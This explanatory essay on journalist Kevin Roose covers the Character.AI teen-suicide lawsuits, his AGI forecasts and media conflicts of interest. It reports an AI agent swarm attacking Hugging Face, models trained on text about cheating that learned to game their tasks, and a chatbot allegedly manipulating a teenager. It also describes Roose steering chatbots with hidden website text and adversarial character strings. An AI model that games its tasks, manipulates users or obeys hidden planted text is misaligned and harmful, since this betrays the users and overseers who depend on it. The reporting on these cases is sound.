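In October 2024, Roose reported on Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide that February. For months, Setzer had exchanged messages on Character.AI with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He knew it was not a person, and a notice in the app reminded users that the characters' words were made up. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually manipulative relationship and told him it loved him, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that Setzer had been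 struggling with his mental health.

This is close to what Roose had asked his interviewer to imagine in March 2023, and it is probably his early warning that has held up best. But the two cases differ in a way that affects what companies should do. Sydney's declaration of love was a malfunction in a search product, and Microsoft suppressed it within days. On Character.AI, emotional attachment to a character was a large part of the appeal. Some experts cited in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) blame such bonds on basic features of chatbots: their humanlike manner, their capacity for long conversations and their memory for personal details. The same features do much to make a chatbot less boring, which Roose had been asking for that February.

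No court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. A federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's suit on free-speech grounds. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle it and several other suits. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. Google was a defendant because it had rehired Character.AI's founders in 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology. The families' lawyers also argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google while working on LaMDA, the model that Blake Lemoine had believed was sentient. The court dismissed Garcia's case because of the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise it or reopen the case. In October, CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) still listed Garcia's case among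 five that the company had agreed to settle.

Character.AI had meanwhile added pop-up messages pointing users to mental health resources, and in October 2025 it announced that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawyers for the families worried about how the company would enforce the rule and how suddenly losing the chatbots would affect teenagers who had come to depend on them. A year later the company filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer.

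On 2 December 2026, Character.ai named a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

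Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that forty-two state attorneys general had moved in November to block the sale over the users' conversations. They say the company holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. A court hearing is due in December. Early on, Roose worried more about what a chatbot might talk vulnerable people into than about what they might tell it and who would own the record afterwards.

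### The chatbots that disliked Roose

After the Sydney conversation, some newly released AI models described Roose with suspicion or hostility. When asked how it felt about him, Meta's Llama 3 answered, "I hate Kevin Roose". Roose wrote that the models "saw me as a threat" because they had read the coverage of Sydney and learned to associate his name with the downfall of a well-known chatbot.

Roose set out to change chatbots' answers about him and published the results on 30 August 2024 as *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* He first consulted a company in the new field of AI optimisation, which tries to improve how chatbots describe its clients, much as search optimisation tries to raise their Google rankings. The company advised him to work on the web pages that chatbots consulted about him. He also added flattering text for chatbots to his own website, where human visitors would not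 notice it, and tried a computer-generated sequence of characters designed to steer a model's answer. The sequence changes only the text a model reads, not its software, although Rohit Bhargava, a business author, described it as a secret piece of code inserted into the AI.

The chatbots became friendlier, and Roose writes on his website that the effort worked, "sort of". To check whether chatbots were reading the hidden text, he had included an absurd claim about himself. ChatGPT found the claim but treated it as a joke.

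Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose that chatbots are "highly suggestible" and that text a model memorises from the internet is "memorialized" in it. Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, also told him, in a remark quoted in Simple Model's *Is AI Too Gullible to Trust?*, "These models hallucinate, they can be manipulated, and it's hard to trust them." If a columnist can improve his reputation by manipulating chatbots, a company can presumably do the same for a bad product. Roose expected a cat-and-mouse game between chatbot makers and people trying to manipulate the chatbots.

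Riedl's point about memory probably explains the chatbots' original hostility better than the later improvement. A chatbot can get information about Roose from its training data, which stay fixed until the company retrains the model, or from pages it looks up while answering. The answers improved while he was still working on the column, too soon for retraining, so his changes must have worked through the pages the chatbots looked up. The models presumably still retained whatever they had learned about him in training.

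The web developer Baldur Bjarnason thought Roose had completely misread what happened. He wrote that when a chatbot that models the internet says it hates Roose, it is repeating the usual online response to his name, "I hate that guy", rather than judging him. Bjarnason was joking at Roose's expense, but he may have been partly right. By March 2023, trolls were already pursuing Roose and blaming him for killing Sydney, whom they called their girlfriend. A model could have picked up the hostility from their posts, or from neutral news reports combined with many stories in which machines take revenge. Roose's experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. That would require training one model with the articles and posts about him and another without them.

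Researchers have since tested the more general question of whether text about misbehaving AI makes later models misbehave. In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about AI systems that cheat on their tasks to get a higher score. The documents discussed the cheating without demonstrating it, but the models still became more inclined to cheat. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the worst of the behaviour.

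In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models give misaligned answers more often, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent. Both effects shrank after the usual later training but did not disappear.

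These results make Roose's explanation more plausible without confirming it. The researchers added large amounts of text written for the purpose, whereas coverage of Roose's conversation is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. They also measured models' general behavior, not what models write about a named person. The second study is fairly encouraging for anyone who worries that reporting on AI's failures will teach later models to fail. It suggests that developers can counter the effect by adding examples of better behavior, and that journalists need not stop writing about the failures.

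## Roose's AGI forecasts and the criticism of his coverage

In August 2022, Roose reported other people's forecasts of transformative AI and told readers he was not asking them to take a side. He took a side himself on 14 March 2025, when his Times column *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready.* opened with eight statements that begin "I believe". Other outlets reprinted the column, including the Oman Observer under the title *AI will soon be smarter than humans*, and critics responded within weeks.

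### The case for taking AGI seriously

Roose defined AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This definition doesn't specify, for example, whether the human is an average person or an expert, or how often the system may fail. He expected people to argue over whether the first announced AGI was "real", but thought these arguments mostly wouldn't matter because humans would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way.

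He also wrote that he "used to scoff at the idea". Like his memory of rolling his eyes at Lemoine, this is more dismissive than what he published in 2022. He said expert opinion and improvements in the models changed his mind, and he did not mention Sydney.

Roose first argued that the people closest to the technology were the most worried about it. When he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter or Foursquare was warning that their apps could cause chaos, but AI labs were now testing their own models for scheming and deception. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told Roose in February that systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything" were a year or two away. Roose acknowledged that executives profit from such predictions, but said that independent experts made similar ones, including Geoffrey Hinton,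 Yoshua Bengio and Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's top AI expert.

These names suggest that some people outside the AI companies shared the worry, but not that it was typical. Roose named no sceptic and gave the doubters a single sentence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, cites a survey from the same month in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods rather than dates, and Roose allowed that more breakthroughs might be needed. Still, when the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage told Roose that expecting AGI this decade had become "a near-consensus", Brundage was probably describing the kind of people Roose met in San Francisco.

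Roose's evidence that the models were improving quickly is stronger, because readers could check it. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9 percent on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition math problems. Several months later, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, which scored 74 percent. Programmers told Roose that AI was writing most of their code. A partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator said that a quarter of the companies in its current group were using AI to write nearly all of theirs.

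Finally, Roose argued that preparing too much would be a smaller mistake than preparing too little. He wanted stronger cybersecurity, rules against the most serious AI harms, faster approval of AI-designed drugs, and modern energy infrastructure, and he called these ideas sensible "with or without AGI". That makes them easy to accept, but it means AGI adds little to the case for them. Some are also expensive. According to AI Now, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change in the long run.

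Roose's list contains nothing about wages, unions or how to share the gains, which he had treated as the central problem of automation a little over two years earlier.

### A forecast about companies

In the column, Roose predicted that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly in 2025. This dated forecast is about what companies will announce. A company could claim AGI for a system that falls short of his definition, or build one that meets it without announcing it.

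Companies also have their own reasons for making or avoiding the claim, because contract terms can make an AGI announcement partly a negotiating move. In *Q&A* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review interview, the technology critic Max Read pointed out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let it end the partnership once its board declared AGI. AI Now adds that the agreement defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

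When Roose wrote, others had already come close to claiming AGI. Microsoft researchers had titled a 2023 paper on GPT-4 "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", and Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Roose didn't specify how explicit a claim would have to be, or whether a chief executive's remark in an interview would count. His forecast can't be proved wrong before the end of 2027. Newton and Roose (2026) explained the thinking behind their new show that October in *Introducing Machine Gods*. They cited no such claim and wrote of a "post-AGI utopia" as something that boosters promise.

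Later in the column, Roose made a riskier prediction, almost in passing. He wrote that preparation would be worthwhile even if AGI arrived in 2036, "a decade later than I expect". So he expected AGI itself, not just a claim to have achieved it, in about 2026.

The models have improved a great deal since then. Newton and Roose describe software solving decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon. This is strong evidence against the view in 2025 that progress had plateaued.

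Such results don't settle whether Roose was right about 2026. AI Now had objected that companies were measuring their progress toward AGI with tests such as FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems with definite answers, and its objection still has some force. Such problems are easier to train for and grade than much of what people do at work, and Roose's definition of AGI covers almost all cognitive tasks. In their October essay, he and Newton conceded that the first waves of AI had "yet to deliver the miracles" promised by the laboratories' chief executives. Roose was right about the direction and speed of AI progress, but his date was probably somewhat early.

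### From *Hard Fork* to *Machine Gods*

Roose's other platform was *Hard Fork*. Newton (2026) recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* that ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the show began, and that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google soon became regular guests. The hosts asked them how they planned to build their systems safely, and also interviewed academics, teachers, students and doctors. "The more we talked about AI, the more people listened," Newton wrote. The larger audience was a sign of public interest, and it also gave the hosts a commercial reason to keep talking about AI.

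The two hosts say they don't agree on everything, but they had similar views on the importance of AGI. Newton had argued before Roose's column appeared that sceptics downplayed AI's abilities at their own risk, and he still has little patience with them. In his farewell to the show, he described the ridicule of the Sydney column as an early case of commentators straining to deny that anything important was happening. Some critics did deny it, but others accepted the transcript and objected to how Roose had obtained and framed it.

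Roose announced in June 2026 that he was leaving the Times, and *Hard Fork* ended in September. He and Newton each own half of a new company, Machine Gods Media. NPR distributes the company's show, sells its advertising, and plans to put it on the radio in early 2027. In *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), Newton said that one attraction was NPR's reach among policymakers in Washington.

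*The AGI Chronicles*, which came out on 6 October, draws on more than 150 interviews, by Roose's count. According to the publisher's summary on Booktopia, it covers the disagreements that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI, Altman's firing and return, and Google's frantic attempt to catch up. Kirkus Reviews describes it as a record of "the strangest decade in our history". Unlike the March 2025 column, the book has more to offer on how the companies got here than on when AGI will arrive.

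Newton and Roose call the approach of their new show "AI realism" and place it between two groups. Sceptics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, think language models have flaws that will keep them from anything like superintelligence. Accelerationists want the government to advance and spread the technology as quickly as possible. The hosts instead offer "considered uncertainty". Roose told Flynn and Fischer that "we are not doomers", and both hosts believe that neither dystopia nor utopia is inevitable.

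The essay is a little less firm. The hosts admit to "doomer moments" over the past four years but say they have always resisted being doomer journalists, because coverage that only makes room for panic leaves people feeling hopeless. This is a reason to choose a certain tone, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. A reporter who thought one probable would have to say so, however discouraging it was. The hosts seem to accept this, since they promise to take insiders' warnings seriously even when doing so is "mostly a bummer". Roose gave no probability of catastrophe in the March 2025 column, where he wrote that it might be too early to say whether AGI would be great or terrible. His public remarks can be darker than the slogan. The headline of CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, from 1 October 2026, quotes him: "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths."

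### Hype and who profits from it

Read objected first to the term AGI, telling the Columbia Journalism Review that it has no widely accepted definition with a measurable component, and that the idea of a moment when everyone agrees it has arrived comes from films and stories. He placed Roose's column in a cycle of hype and scepticism that began with ChatGPT in 2022. He granted that the technology was advancing and that people in the industry do talk about AGI. But he thought journalists should keep some distance from how the industry describes itself, because a reporter who announces that AGI is coming helps AI companies raise money and becomes "part of the industry".

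He also had a more practical worry, that employers who read that AGI is two years away may cut staff whether or not the software can do the work. In his view, whether AI replaces workers will depend on decisions by a small number of people, and journalists still have some influence with them. Roose held a similar view when he wrote *Futureproof*.

AI Now's criticism also applies to Roose's alarmed insiders. The institute argues that people who warn of existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because their warnings make AI systems seem all-powerful. If so, the insiders' alarm adds to the hype instead of checking it. AI Now also thinks that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists. Roose, however, wanted governments to act, and complained in his column that no level of government had a realistic plan.

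AI Now quotes the phrase "just around the corner" from Roose's column as an example of what AI firms argue. Roose attributes that view to engineers and entrepreneurs he meets. The attribution matters, but he also tells readers that what is happening in AI is bigger than most people understand, so the institute did not badly misread him.

Roose had anticipated some of these complaints. He wrote that journalists who take AI progress seriously risk being mocked as "gullible dupes or industry shills", and that he had formed his views through reporting and had no AI portfolio to promote. Read thought Roose exaggerated the opposition. He said that the best-known technology columnists at the biggest papers were believers, and that hostile replies on social media had probably given Roose an unrepresentative impression.

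Roose's reply to questions about definitions is that it mostly won't matter which system counts as AGI. That is good enough for a reader wondering whether to take AI seriously, but not for a contract that depends on the term or for his own forecast. On his website, Roose now describes the column as explaining why people should take "the possibility of transformative AI seriously". Read would have had less to object to in that version, which mentions neither AGI nor a date.

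The events of 2026 make it harder to dismiss the alarm as salesmanship. Newton and Roose recount how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A series of employees then left the laboratories to warn of catastrophic risks, which does not obviously help sell the products. The fear also predates the products. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) notes that the executives in his book have been fighting about rogue AI for a decade or more. AI Now could fairly answer that OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement already paired enormous benefits with enormous damage, when OpenAI needed to attract people and money.

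Read's main complaint still stands. He never denied that AI was powerful, and said reporters could describe its power without adopting the industry's favourite term. The October essay doesn't address his point, because he is neither a sceptic nor an accelerationist in the hosts' sense. The hosts suggest that self-interest partly motivates both groups. They don't ask whether it also motivates the insiders they trust, who "have been right about a lot of things", but whose careers also depend on AI being important.

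Read also wanted a believer to explain why AI would succeed where cryptocurrency had not. Newton and Roose had a personal reason to address this, having pitched *Hard Fork* in 2021 expecting to cover crypto. Newton still fears that if they had started a little earlier, the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried would have come on the show and "beguiled us". Also in 2021, Roose auctioned one of his columns for charity as a non-fungible token, a kind of crypto collectible, which sold for $560,000. The simplest answer to Read is that people use chatbots. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when Roose wrote his column, and his publisher now says more than a billion people use AI every day. Crypto never found everyday uses on that scale, though the popularity of chatbots is not evidence that AGI is near.

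### Access and conflicts of interest

The publisher's blurb in Adlibris' *AGI Chronicles* (2026) promotes the book by citing Roose's "unprecedented access" to the leading AI companies. A critic of access journalism would see that access as a problem, because companies decide what a visitor sees and a reporter who needs the next interview has a reason to go easy on them.

Roose's reporting is evidence against part of the charge, because he covered stories that a reporter mainly interested in staying on good terms with Altman would have avoided. He wrote about the OpenAI employees who turned against the company in 2024 and reported their claim about unapproved Bing tests. For the second episode of *Machine Gods*, he and Newton invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

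But the dissidents and the executives both believe the technology is about to become enormously powerful, and they disagree about how to handle it. A reporter can interview both sides for years without testing their shared belief. The remedy is to give equal time to well-informed people who reject it, which the March 2025 column did not do. The rapid progress since then has made this omission look less serious for Roose's claims about capabilities, but not for his claims about timing or about who will benefit.

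Newton disclosed at the top of his farewell to *Hard Fork* that his fiancé works at Anthropic. This tie now concerns Roose too, since Newton owns half of their company and Anthropic's break with OpenAI is a large part of Roose's book. Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) lists three financial supporters of the show: Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI. The hosts promise that funders will not influence editorial decisions. NPR featured *The AGI Chronicles* as a book of the day in November, but it earns money from Roose's show, so its interest in the book is not independent.

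Roose's employers have had interests too, though opposing ones. When he wrote his AGI column, the Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which he disclosed in the column. The Atlantic, where he now writes, made a deal with OpenAI. His view of AI's importance was much the same before and after the move, which suggests that neither publisher's interest explains it.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a promotional email in which the hosts promise to examine what AI companies are doing, not just what they say they are doing. Anthropic would be the hardest test of that promise, because Newton's fiancé works there and because it is the lab where Roose has spent the most time reporting on the staff's anxieties from the inside.
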